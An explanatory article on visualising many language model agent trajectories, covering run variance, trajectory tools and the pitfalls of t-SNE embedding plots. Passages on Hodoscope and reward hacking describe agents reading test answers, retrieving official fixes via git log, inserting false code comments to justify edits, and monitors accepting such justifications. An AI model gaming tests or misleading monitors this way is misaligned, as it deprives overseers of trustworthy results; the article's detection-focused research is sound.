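# Visualising and inspecting the trajectories of language model agents across many runs

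## Agent trajectories and why people plot many of them

A language model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It picks an action, a tool such as a command line, code editor or web browser carries the action out, and the model reads the result before picking the next action. Each attempt at a task leaves a log, and researchers who test agents now collect thousands of these logs, far more than anyone will read. Trajectory visualisation is meant to show what the logs contain by drawing many of them in one picture, as points on a map of similar actions, clouds of frequent words, timelines, or graphs and flow diagrams that merge the runs.

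### Runs, steps and trajectories

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. The same agent can try the same task many times, and each try is a separate run. Each turn of the loop is a step, which has three parts: an observation (what the agent sees, such as a web page or the output of a command), a reasoning text (what the model writes before it acts) and an action. The trajectory is the full record of the run. Ou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AgentDiagnose*, write it as

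$$T = (o_1, r_1, a_1), (o_2, r_2, a_2), \ldots, (o_n, r_n, a_n)$$

where $o_i$ is the observation at step $i$, $r_i$ the reasoning text, $a_i$ the action and $n$ the number of steps.

Take a small coding task. Django, a Python framework for building websites, has a class named Paginator that splits a long list into pages, and one issue in its repository asks for a method that lets a program loop over the pages directly. Here is an invented and much simplified run at that issue:

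| Step | Observation | Reasoning text | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The text of the issue | "I need to find the Paginator class." | Search the core directory for the class name |
| 2 | One match, in paginator.py | "I should see how it produces pages now." | Open the file |
| 3 | The source code of the class | "A short method can go through the page numbers." | Insert the new method |
| 4 | A message that the edit succeeded | "I should check that nothing broke." | Run the tests |

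The output of the tests would arrive as $o_5$, at the start of a fifth step. Other researchers put the observation at the end of the step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) represents a run as an opening prompt followed by alternating model outputs and environment responses. The choice matters only when someone plots actions against the observations that prompted them, because an error of one position pairs every action with its own result.

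A model's behaviour also depends a good deal on the harness, or scaffold, which is the software that supplies its tools and passes the results back. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 made 92.4% of its edits with the built-in editing tool in one harness and 37.0% in another. Comparisons therefore usually treat the same model in two harnesses as two agents.

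The reasoning text is the easiest part of a trajectory to over-interpret, because it may not reflect what determined the action. Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026), in *Graphectory Viewer*, noticed that agents sometimes run complicated multi-stage commands after a shallow thought, and sometimes write at length before a trivial command. Badertdinov and Golubev leave out the reasoning texts and say they describe only the observable workflow.

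### How much there is to read

The corpus behind Graphectory Viewer comes from 4,000 attempts to repair bugs in real Python projects, using four models in each of two harnesses, SWE-agent and OpenHands. Of these attempts, 3,973 produced a non-empty trajectory. Jyu and colleagues report an average of 35,664 lines and 3,047,249 characters per trajectory. Reading an average trajectory at 250 words a minute would take about 34 hours. The whole corpus contains roughly 12 billion characters.

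The length of a log is a poor guide to how much an agent did. Claude Sonnet 4 produced 144,587 log lines per run in SWE-agent and 2,004 in OpenHands, but its OpenHands runs contained more distinct actions (about 60, compared with 46). Most of the difference in length probably comes from how each harness writes its log. This is one reason tools count actions, or turn each trajectory into a graph of its distinct actions, as Graphectory does, before plotting anything.

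Larger collections include the 143,209 coding trajectories from 125 agent configurations that Badertdinov and Golubev analysed. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, gathered 345,667 public trajectories from 21 benchmarks and reduced them to a sample of 27,803. That still left 947,383 steps, about 34 per run, and they used a language model to label the sample.

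### Why one run is not enough

The same agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so a researcher who avoids the reading problem by closely studying only one run per task may misjudge the agent.

Bjarnason and colleagues observed this on the Paginator issue. They ran one model, Qwen3-32B, twice at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always choose the most likely next word and so produce the same text each time. Rounding errors and the way servers batch requests can still make runs differ. The two reasoning texts matched for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). At the 94th, one run began to describe a plan to search for the class, and the other a plan to check the source code. The first searched a single file whose path it had assumed, inserted the method in the wrong place, broke the syntax and failed. The second searched the whole directory, looked at more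 of the code and solved the task. Anyone who read only one of these logs would have been confident in a wrong idea of what the agent does on this issue.

The case belongs to an experiment of 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests that decide success. Each agent went through the full set ten times. Its success rate moved by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten, depending on the agent. Much more movement sits underneath, at the level of single tasks. If $c$ of $m$ runs at a task succeed, then for $k$ runs drawn at random from the $m$,

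$$P(\text{at least one succeeds}) = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad P(\text{all succeed}) = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

One agent (the model DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness) succeeded in 34.4% of runs, averaged over all tasks. With five runs per task, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. So for more than a third of the tasks, five logs would typically include both a success and a failure.

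Agents differ in how much their results vary when they repeat a task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that, of 50 repeated tasks, the share with varying results ranged from 18% for one model to 46% for another. The 46% figure is uncertain, because a separate campaign with the same model, on the 87 tasks from which the 50 came, gave 25.3%.

### Why a success rate is not enough

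Repeated runs give a better estimate of an agent's success rate, which is what most benchmarks publish. This rate is useful for ranking agents, but it shows little about how they work, because quite different behaviour can produce the same number.

Badertdinov and Golubev tested this on all 60 pairs of agents in their corpus that used the same harness with different models and had success rates within one percentage point of each other on at least 50 shared tasks. They compared each pair on six measures of workflow, including the number of actions, the share of actions used to explore the code and the number of times the agent ran tests. Every pair differed reliably on at least two measures, and 58 of the 60 on at least three.

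Some of that could be run-to-run noise, so they also split the runs of single agents into random halves and compared the halves. The halves differed on three or more measures in only 0.78% of splits, which makes noise a poor explanation for the 58 pairs. However, they differed on at least one measure in 30.5% of splits, so anyone comparing six measures at once on a dashboard will often see a difference between two sets of runs from the same agent.

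Two agents with equal success rates may have solved different tasks, or solved the same task in different ways. On an issue labelled pypsa-1653, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both had a 100% success rate over five runs each. On average, Opus took 62.4 actions and ran tests 12.4 times per run, while Sol took 15.0 actions and ran tests 3.4 times.

The same thing happens with agents that operate websites. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built ten test sites that record what each click means, which let them measure finding the right item separately from carrying out the requested action on it. Two small agents, UI-TARS and GUI-Owl, had similar success rates of 37.1% and 34.4%, but they need different fixes. UI-TARS found the right item more often (49.2% of tasks against 43.3%), while GUI-Owl more often completed the action once it had found the item (78.6% against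 73.9%). For each agent, the product of these two rates is close to its overall success rate.

Successful runs also vary in quality. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, describe two agents that reached nearly the same fix for another Django issue. One took 15 steps, including two repeats of a failed edit, and ran a test it had written. The other took nine steps and submitted without running any tests. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, classed 10.7% of 1,136 passing coding runs as "Lucky", meaning a weak process happened to end in a correct patch. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) reports at least one deviation or loop in 51% of 1,294 successful runs by agents using graphical interfaces. The two percentages measure different faults by different rules, so the difference between them means little.

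The most worrying kind of success is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test in a way its designers did not intend. A coding agent might read the expected answers in a test file and write a program that returns exactly those answers. The tests pass and the success rate goes up, so the problem can't be detected from the success rate. It might be visible in the trajectory, which records the agent opening the test file. Badertdinov and Golubev say that auditing trajectories could reveal reward hacking, but they leave this to future work.

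### From replaying one run to surveying many

Many of the early tools made a single run easier to read. SWE-agent came with an inspector that lays out a run as formatted text. AgentLab, a toolkit for web agents, has a viewer called AgentXRay, which *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Chezelles et al., 2024) presents as a way to find the exact moment of a bad decision. The user picks one log and sees the goal, observation, action and prompts, step by step. *Agent Trajectory Explorer* (Desmond, Lee et al., 2025) describes IBM's viewer, which shows a run as a sequence of thoughts, actions and observations, with buttons for approving or rejecting individual thoughts and actions. The viewer also has a raw mode similar to the SWE-agent inspector. These tools work well if the user already knows which run to open. Desmond and colleagues listed comparison between versions of an agent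 among the features still to come.

Simulated societies have a different crowding problem, because many agents live side by side in one virtual town. Developers usually watched these simulations as a replayable video. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2024) asked four developers and four lay users to explore a town of 25 agents and say aloud what they were looking for. The participants wanted to zoom out for long relationships and zoom in for single decisions, but the video had one fixed level of detail. They had to wind back and forth to find out why an agent had done something. The resulting system, *AgentLens* (unrelated to the later tool of the same name for grading coding runs), draws each agent as a coloured curve through time and place. Clicking a point on a curve opens the events there and their possible causes, and a third view shows the matching scene in the town. AgentLens shows many agents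 in one simulation and does not address how to compare repeated attempts at a task.

Tools for whole experiments followed in 2025. Bula, Pujar and colleagues (2025) argued in their paper on *SeaView*, an interface for software engineering agents, that a time saving that looks small for one experiment adds up over many. The generations of tools are not clearly separated, and Jyu and colleagues still class SeaView with those that mainly replay individual runs.

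AgentDiagnose, which Ou and colleagues presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025 and designed mainly for web tasks, put several overviews into one dashboard:

- An embedding plot shows verbs and nouns from the reasoning texts as points. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a piece of text, and the plot places words with similar embeddings near one another.
- Word clouds show the most frequent phrases in the reasoning texts, with verb-noun pairs such as "create project" among them.
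- A timeline for each run has a coloured block for every web page the agent visited and a dot for every action it took there.
- A reading panel holds the trajectories themselves, next to scores from a language model judge (a language model that reads a trajectory and grades it) on qualities such as backtracking and self-verification. The scores agree only moderately with human ones overall.

The plot and the clouds are based on what the agent wrote, so a cluster around "create project" contains runs whose reasoning mentions creating a project, whether or not the agent created one.

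Ou and colleagues also describe a workflow in which the user skims the trajectories for patterns, then selects a few for close study. For example, someone investigating failures on GitLab, a code-hosting site, can draw a box around the points near "set project", and the dashboard shows the runs those points came from. This narrows thousands of logs to few enough for a person to read and check whether the pattern is real.

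Most later tools keep this habit in some form. Graphectory Viewer has a flow diagram for the whole corpus and a graph for each run, where clicking an action opens the original observation, thought and command. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same idea to a single long research run. It draws a tree of the directions the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, and users can open a branch's products, such as a set of papers, as a table or a graph.

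## Turning logs into units that can be plotted

Before plotting trajectories, someone has to choose the unit that each point, word or block in the plot will represent. The unit can be a whole run, a step, a single tool call, a verb with its noun, or a phase of the work, such as locating a bug or testing a fix. Any information the unit leaves out will also be missing from the plot. Most tools choose the unit before the user sees anything, so the choice is easy to overlook.

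Some behaviour is visible only in small units. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, searched 1,200 coding runs for wasted effort. In one run, Claude Code ran the same test eight times without changing its patch and got the same module error every time. To detect this, a program needs the exact test in each call and the position of each edit. A plot of phases would show the eight calls as a long stretch of testing, which could equally be careful work, and a plot of whole runs would show only that the agent solved the task.

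Researchers also have to decide where a unit begins and ends. Claude Code hands some of its exploration to subagents, which report back with a summary. Half of the redundant reading that Hu and colleagues found in its runs was the main agent re-reading code that a subagent had already read. Anyone who counts only the main agent's calls will miss this repetition. Steps are also hard to delimit, because agents often chain several shell commands in one step. Liu and colleagues split such chains into separate actions before building their Graphectory graphs. *TraceView* (2026), a viewer for program-repair runs, converts every log format it accepts into ordered thoughts, actions and results before any labelling starts. Researchers who compare runs of one task sometimes use milestones, which are pieces of progress that several runs reach, possibly in different ways.

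Take step 4 of the invented Paginator run. The agent wrote "I should check that nothing broke" and then issued this command:

`cd /testbed && python tests/runtests.py pagination`

The first half of the command moves to the project's directory and the second half runs Django's pagination tests. Suppose one test failed, so the command ended with exit code 1, which signals an error. A researcher could parse the agent's sentence, ask a language model to summarise the command, or apply fixed rules to it.

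### Parsing the reasoning text

AgentDiagnose uses verbs, nouns and verb-noun pairs from the reasoning texts as its units. Ou and colleagues run the texts through the Berkeley Neural Parser, which works out their grammatical structure. The user then picks one of six options: root verbs, root nouns, root verb-noun pairs, all verbs, all nouns or all verb-noun pairs. The paper doesn't define "root", but it presumably means the main verb of a sentence and the noun that goes with it, such as "create" and "project".

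For the test command, the root verb in the agent's sentence is "check". The option for all verbs adds "broke", and the only candidate for a noun is "nothing". "Run", "test" and "pagination" are absent because the agent didn't write them. On the embedding plot, the point would land near "check", along with steps where an agent checked a price or whether a file existed. If the agent had written "I should run the pagination tests", the same command would have landed near "run test". The failure is also missing because the agent wrote its sentence before the result came back.

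An agent's words can differ greatly from its calls, even though Ou and colleagues present the plot as a view of the agent's actions. In one of their examples, an agent looking for the best seat for a Peloton exercise bike wrote a long paragraph in which it recalled browsing and sorting the accessories, said it needed to analyse the product's details, and considered a different search term. It then made a single call, to go back a page. With all verbs selected, the plot could show browsing, sorting, visiting and analysing for that one call. The parser can also pick up negated verbs, so "I should not delete the branch" can produce a point at "delete branch".

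A claim about what agents did therefore needs the calls themselves. Ou and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the extraction.

### Asking a language model for a summary

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool for finding misbehaviour by comparing groups of runs. The tool's unit of analysis is one tool call together with its result. In AgentDiagnose's notation, this pairs $a_4$ with $o_5$.

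They did not embed the raw text of each call, which tends to cluster by project instead of by purpose. An embedding reflects the words in a text, and many words in a log entry are names from the project. In one of their datasets, a call and its result averaged about 11,000 characters, and a typical command takes up very little of that. Two unrelated calls in Django can therefore share a lot of vocabulary. A search for a function in Django and a search for a function in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, may share little, although the agent is doing the same thing in both.

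A language model first reduces every call to two lines of about ten words each. One line describes what the agent did, and the other gives the inferred reason, beginning with "For". The prompt forbids the names of libraries, files, modules, classes and functions. It also forbids repeating the content of successful output, because rare nouns from the output can dominate the embeddings and create false clusters. If a call failed, the summary must include the failure. In one of the prompt's examples, a command prints lines 360 to 380 of a Django file. The good summary is that the agent read a range of lines from a source file to inspect the surrounding logic, while the bad one mentions registry code and cache clearing.

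Zhong and colleagues tuned the prompt on 19 calls, some of which did the same thing in different projects or with different tools. They revised the wording to give similar calls similar embeddings and keep different calls apart. Without the summaries, their method took longer to reach known misbehaviour on all three test sets.

The test command might become "Ran a set of tests, with one failure" and "For checking that a code change broke nothing". This keeps the kind of action and its outcome but loses the project and the scope, so a run of the pagination tests looks the same as a run of Django's entire test suite. The difference in scope between the single-file search and the directory-wide one mattered a great deal in Bjarnason and colleagues' two Paginator runs, but a summary could easily describe both as a search for a class definition. Without file names, it may also be unclear whether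 an agent opened ordinary source code or the test file with the expected answers. Hodoscope keeps the raw call behind each point, so a user can click on the point to check.

The prompt's rule about failures can itself cause errors. Under this rule the model checks the exit code, but a test command with one failing test often returns the same code as a command that never worked. A careless summary might then be "Failed to run the tests", although the tests ran. When an agent writes a test to reproduce a bug, the test is even supposed to fail.

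The reason line is the most doubtful part, because the model has to guess the motive from the call and its result. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent on a software benchmark that ran `git log`, which lists a project's past changes, to retrieve the official fix. When they showed the call to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether anything was suspicious, the model described it as "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after they explained the exploit. The model was judging the call, not summarising it, but a summariser that made the same mistake would write something like "For understanding recent changes", and the call would be plotted closer to honest debugging. The first line would limit the error, since it would still mention the project's history.

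Agents can also supply a false motive themselves. *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* (2026), a post by the tool's developers, reports that language model monitors frequently accepted an agent's sophisticated justification for reward hacking. An agent can put the justification inside the call, where a summariser will read it. Zhong and colleagues quote an edit in which the agent added a code comment saying that the change matches historical tests, though no such tests existed. They don't score the accuracy of the summaries directly. Their main evidence is that the whole pipeline finds known problems quickly, which it could do even if a fair number of the summaries gave the wrong motive.

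### Applying rules to the command

Graphectory divides bug repair into three phases: localization (finding the faulty code), patching (changing it) and validation (testing the change). Actions that fit none of them, such as submitting the final patch, are labelled "general". If a tool can belong to only one phase, a lookup table supplies the label. For other tools, the algorithm checks whether the action involves a test file and whether the agent has already made an edit.

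| Command or tool | Before any patching | After patching |
|---|---|---|
| `create`, `str_replace`, `insert`, `sed`, `touch` or redirected output, on a test file | Localization | Validation |
| The same commands on any other file | Patching | Patching |
| `grep`, `cat`, `find` or `ls` on a test file | Localization | Validation |
| The same commands on anything else | Localization | Localization |
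| `python` or `pytest` | Localization | Validation |
| Anything else | General | General |

The row for `python` and `pytest` gives the same test command two possible labels. Before an edit, the agent can only learn about the original code from a test, so the command counts as localization (finding the bug), while after an edit it counts as validation because it checks whether the change worked. In the Paginator run, the agent inserted the new method at step 3, so the test command at step 4 is validation, but it would have been localization at step 2.

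The label omits the tests, the reason and the failure, although Graphectory stores the outcome separately. Liu and colleagues write the 15-step Django run from their introduction as $L_5P_5LPV$, which means five localization actions, five patching actions, then one each of localization, patching and validation. Failed edits in that run get the same symbol as successful ones.

Two authors and GPT-5 independently labelled the actions to decide which phases each tool could belong to. The authors chose GPT-5 because it wasn't one of the models under test. They relied on documentation and command manuals and avoided language models, so that GPT-5 wouldn't influence their own labels. If all three annotators agreed on a label, it was accepted. Otherwise the two authors discussed it, considering GPT-5's reasoning, and settled on one. The rules in the table came out of these discussions, after all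 three annotators had noted that some tools serve several phases. The paper doesn't report how often the three agreed. They also seem to have labelled each command by its general purpose, so the procedure doesn't show how often the finished rules label a real step correctly.

The published rules can misclassify commands. They treat `sed` as an editing command, but `sed -n` only prints lines, and Hu and colleagues found that Mini-SWE-Agent, a harness in which agents work through shell commands, often leads agents to use it for reading. Under the rules as printed, reading a source file this way counts as patching. The next test then counts as validation, so a run in which the agent has changed nothing can appear to follow the textbook order of localization, patching and validation. The rules can also miss real edits, because agents in Mini-SWE-Agent sometimes write Python scripts that edit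 the code, and the `python` row has no case for an edit. The released code may handle these cases better. These errors matter in practice because Liu and colleagues list Mini-SWE-Agent among the harnesses that Graphectory supports.

Graphectory merges identical actions into one node of its graph, and each node has one phase. If an agent runs exactly the same test before and after an edit, that node would seem to need two phase labels, and the published definitions don't explain how to resolve this.

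Other papers divide runs into phases differently. *AgentLens*, the tool for grading coding runs, also uses rules that depend on earlier edits, but it labels test commands such as `pytest` as verification. When an agent rereads a source file it has edited, AgentLens labels the step verification, whereas Graphectory labels it localization. On 200 labelled states, AgentLens reports 96.0% agreement across seven annotators (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.933, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). This is good evidence that people can apply its categories consistently, but not that the categories suit every question. *CodeTracer* (2026) has five stages, including separate ones for checking the environment and installing dependencies. Diagrams of the same logs could look quite different with CodeTracer's stages than with Graphectory's phases.

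### Cost, repeatability and errors

Rules take the least time and money to run once someone has written them. Liu and colleagues ran all their automated analyses of 4,000 runs within four minutes. The parser in AgentDiagnose also avoids calling a large language model for every step, though Ou and colleagues report no timings. Hodoscope needs one such call per action. Zhong and colleagues paid about $35 for 11,855 actions, or 0.3 cents each. At that price, the 947,383 steps that Zhao and colleagues sampled would cost about $2,800, if the log entries were of similar length. A large study could afford that, but it would be annoying to pay it again after changing the prompt. Cheaper models worked about as well in Zhong and colleagues' tests.

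The parser and the rules should give the same units each time they process the same log, but a summariser may not, for the same reasons that agents vary between runs. Zhong and colleagues repeated their experiments on ten random subsamples but kept the summaries fixed, so the spread in their results doesn't include variation between summaries of the same log.

Language model summaries probably transfer most easily to new kinds of task, since a model can describe a click in a browser just as well as a shell command. But all three of Hodoscope's test sets involve coding, and someone would have to decide which details to remove for each new kind of task. Summaries of a shopping agent's actions, for example, might need to keep the type of product but leave out the name of the shop. The parser works for any agent that writes ordinary sentences before acting, but fails if the agent acts without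 writing. Rules need a new entry for each new tool and new phases for each new kind of work, since an agent that books flights has no "patching" phase. Hu and colleagues combined rules with labels from a language model, which is sensible if the rules cover most steps.

The errors also look different once they reach a plot:

| Unit | Typical error | Effect on the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Verb and noun | The agent mentions something it doesn't do, or words the same call differently | Points for actions that never happened, and one behaviour spread over several places |
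| Two-line summary | A wrong motive, or a project name that slips through | Suspicious calls among harmless ones, or clusters that follow projects |
| Phase | A read that counts as an edit, or a tool without a rule | False changes of phase, or steps missing from the sequence |

Errors from rules are the most dangerous kind when comparing agents, because the same mistake recurs wherever a harness leads agents to use the same command. Suppose a rule labels every `sed` command as an edit. If one harness has a built-in file viewer and another leaves its agents to read files with `sed -n`, the second group will seem to start patching earlier. More runs would make that difference look more reliable. Reading a few raw log entries from each group next to their labels would quickly expose the error.

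## Embedding plots of actions

To draw a unit, such as a verb-noun pair or a two-line summary, on an embedding plot, a tool computes an embedding of the unit's text and then projects it down to two coordinates. Both steps lose information, but most misreadings of these plots come from the projection.

### From a text to a dot

An embedding model is a neural network trained to give similar lists of numbers to texts with similar meanings. AgentDiagnose uses one called Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B unless the user picks another. A list usually has hundreds or thousands of numbers, so it marks a point in a space with that many dimensions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. For lists scaled to length 1, the cosine also fixes the distance $d_{ij}$ between two lists $x_i$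 and $x_j$:

$$d_{ij}^2 = 2 - 2\cos(x_i, x_j)$$

AgentDiagnose projects the embeddings with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out its steps. The method first turns the distances from each point $i$ into probabilities that the other points are its neighbours:

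$$P_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2}}$$

Here is an invented example with only four phrases, seen from "create project", with $2\sigma_i^2 = 0.2$:

| Phrase | Cosine with "create project" | Squared distance | Neighbour probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "set project" | 0.90 | 0.2 | 62% |
| "fork project" | 0.85 | 0.3 | 38% |
| "check price" | 0.30 | 1.4 | 0.15% |

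Each point $i$ has its own width $\sigma_i$, which controls how fast the probability falls with distance. Users set one number for the whole plot, the perplexity $\rho$, and the algorithm searches for the $\sigma_i$ at which the entropy of point $i$'s probabilities equals $\log_2 \rho$. A point that divided its probability equally among $\rho$ others would have that entropy, so the perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours that get a substantial share of each point's probability. The perplexity is just under 2 in the example, and typical values are between 5 and 50.

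The two directions then get averaged into one value per pair, $P_{ij} = (P_{i|j} + P_{j|i})/2n$, for $n$ points. On the plot, where dot $i$ has position $y_i$, the corresponding value is

$$Q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \|y_k - y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

This function has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls much more slowly with distance than the exponential does. A flat page has far less room than a space with a thousand dimensions, and without the heavy tail the moderately distant points would crowd into the middle. The algorithm then moves the dots in small steps to reduce the divergence between the two sets of values:

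$$\mathrm{KL}(P \| Q) = \sum_{i \neq j} P_{ij} \log \frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

Since $P_{ij}$ multiplies each term, separating two true neighbours greatly increases the loss, while the exact distance between two unrelated points hardly affects it. The axes have no meaning, and the plot can be rotated or mirrored without changing $Q$. The process stops at an arrangement that no small move improves, which may not be the best one, so different starting positions can lead to different plots.

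Principal component analysis (PCA) is older and simpler than t-SNE. It finds the two directions in which the embeddings vary most and plots each point's position along them. It preserves large distances better than t-SNE does, but groups that differ only in other directions overlap. UMAP, which dates from 2018, links each point to its nearest neighbours in a graph and arranges the dots to reproduce that graph. Its plots look like t-SNE plots, and people misread them in similar ways.

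### Selecting a region in AgentDiagnose

In the GitLab example from AgentDiagnose, the dots near "set project" include "create project" and "fork project", so a user can draw a box around them to bring up the runs for all three phrases. A text search for "set project" would miss runs in which the agent wrote "create project", and the user might not think to search for "fork project".

The selection only suggests which actions to read. It mixes different operations (forking copies an existing project, which can fail for different reasons from creating an empty one) and includes both successes and failures. It can also miss related phrases because each phrase has only one position in the plot. For example, "delete project" is related both to other project actions and to other deletions, but its dot may be near only one of these groups. Listing the phrases whose original embeddings have the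 highest cosine similarity to "set project" would find related phrases that the projection has placed elsewhere.

It also matters whether a tool draws one dot per distinct phrase or one per occurrence. Ou and colleagues refer to "the point" of "set project", which suggests one per phrase. With one dot per phrase, a phrase from a single run looks the same as one from 500 runs, so the plot shows which phrases agents used but not how often they used each one.

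Plotting one dot per occurrence would show frequency but could spoil the arrangement. If "create project" occurs 500 times, each dot's nearest neighbours are its 499 identical copies, which at a perplexity of 30 take up all of its neighbour probability. If "fork project" is just as common, the probabilities between the two phrases drop to zero, and the formula no longer pulls their dots together. The plot would then show a tight cluster for each phrase, placed more or less arbitrarily.

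### Why gaps, areas and clumps mislead

Cluster areas on a t-SNE plot mean very little, because t-SNE gives each point its own width $\sigma_i$. The widths are small in dense clusters and large in loose ones, so points in both have about the same neighbour probabilities. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) generated two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the two looked about the same size on the plots. A compact or densely packed patch of dots is therefore no sign that the agents behaved uniformly there.

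Gaps between clusters are unreliable because the probabilities for distant pairs are all close to zero. If "check price" in the example had a squared distance of 2.0 instead of 1.4, its probability would fall from 0.15% to 0.008%, which would hardly affect the plot. Wattenberg and colleagues also plotted three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. The clusters looked equally spaced at low perplexities, while a perplexity of 50 showed the spacing well. When they increased the clusters to 200 points each, none of the perplexities they tried showed the spacing well.

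A gap can also make a weak separation look strong. Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance in the formula for $P_{j|i}$ multiplies every exponential in the numerator and denominator by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels out. In the example, adding 1 gives squared distances of 1.2, 1.3 and 2.4. The squared distance of "check price" falls from seven times that of "set project" to twice, but the probabilities are still 62%, 38% and 0.15%.

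Bergam and colleagues turned this into a theorem about the silhouette score, a common measure of how well separated clusters are. For a point whose average distance is $a$ to its own cluster and $b$ to the nearest other cluster, the score is

$$S = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and the score of a dataset is the average over its points. It ranges from −1 to 1, with values near 0 meaning almost no separation. They proved that for any clustered dataset there is another one with a score as many times smaller as one likes and exactly the same possible t-SNE plots, at every perplexity. They also built such an impostor from real measurements of 2,638 cells, and its plot was almost indistinguishable from the original's. The impostor does keep the order of the distances, so the plot is still right about which points are nearest to which. Only the strength of the separation is lost.

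A t-SNE plot can show clusters that are not in the data. When Wattenberg and colleagues plotted 500 random points from a single 100-dimensional cloud at a perplexity of 2, the points formed pronounced clumps. At that setting only about two neighbours count for each point, so the algorithm pulls together points that are slightly closer to each other by chance. At a perplexity of 30, the same data gave an even cloud.

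t-SNE's treatment of outliers is probably the worst problem for anyone looking for rare misbehaviour. Each point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1 however far away the other points are, so even a very remote point has to stay close to something on the plot. Bergam and colleagues proved a limit on how isolated a plotted point can be, whatever the data. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the ordinary records, while PCA kept most of them apart. An agent's one bizarre action could likewise end up inside an ordinary cluster.

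By contrast, a point that is close to everything can hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at the overall average. With so many dimensions, that point was the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters vanished from the plot. They then tried a milder version on embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles about five topics, where adding 220 points could halve the plot's silhouette score. They chose the positions of these points deliberately, but bland log entries, such as a hundred summaries that amount to "continued the task", could plausibly do something similar by accident, so it may be worth removing them and redrawing the plot.

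### The dispute over using these plots at all

Biologists have argued about embedding plots for years, because they routinely plot single cells by the activity of thousands of genes. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, showed that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably causes severe distortion, and called the plots counter-productive for exploratory work. Geometry supports them, at least for distances, because at most three points can be equally far from one another on a flat page, whereas 1,001 can be in a space with a thousand dimensions.

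Chari and Pachter also compared the usual plots with one that forces the cells into the shape of an elephant, and argued that the usual plots were just as arbitrary. In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak replied that this conclusion depended on inadequate measures of quality. They conceded that t-SNE and UMAP do not preserve distances. But when they measured whether cells kept their neighbours and stayed with others of their type, the elephant plot scored much worse than the t-SNE and UMAP plots.

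The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. The reply is reassuring about using a plot to find texts similar to a given one, as in the GitLab example, but it doesn't help someone judge whether two kinds of action are closely or loosely related.

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*. They consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers. They consider PCA and multidimensional scaling, which tries to reproduce all the distances, better for judging how far apart points or clusters are, how separate labelled classes are and how dense a cluster is. Of the 136 visual analysis papers they reviewed, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. Many papers used t-SNE or UMAP to make those judgements, and more than 40% gave no reason for their choice of method. Three of the 12 practitioners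 they interviewed said they used UMAP because reviewers might object to something less familiar.

These figures measure the risk of wrong conclusions, because Jeon and colleagues counted a paper as misusing a method if the method didn't suit its task, without checking the paper's conclusions. Jeon and colleagues also disagree with Bergam and colleagues about outliers, relying mainly on a user study in which people found outliers more successfully with t-SNE and UMAP than with PCA. Both results could be right, since outliers differ from one dataset to another. An isolated dot is worth inspecting, but a plot without any is poor evidence that nothing odd happened.

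### Checking a cluster

The easiest check is to draw the plot several times with different random starts and perplexities. A cluster that appears from only some random starts is an artefact of the optimisation. One that appears only at very low perplexity is probably the kind of clump seen in random noise. In one of Wattenberg and colleagues' examples, a knotted loop of points, five runs at a perplexity of 2 gave four different shapes, while five runs at 50 gave the same one. Jeon and colleagues mention advice to start from the PCA layout instead of a random one, which gives more faithful plots. Starting from PCA also makes the plots repeatable, which hides any dependence on the random start, so it shouldn't replace the comparison of random starts.

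However, redrawing a plot can't reveal how weak its clusters are. Bergam and colleagues' impostor dataset has weak clusters, yet it produces the same plots as the original at every perplexity. A cluster that appears in all of ten redrawings probably reflects something about which points are near each other, but it may still be barely separated from its surroundings.

A neighbour-preservation score measures how much of the original neighbourhood survives. For each point, take its $k$ nearest neighbours in the original space, $N_k(x_i)$, and on the plot, $N_k(y_i)$, and average the overlap:

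$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k(x_i) \cap N_k(y_i)|}{k}$$

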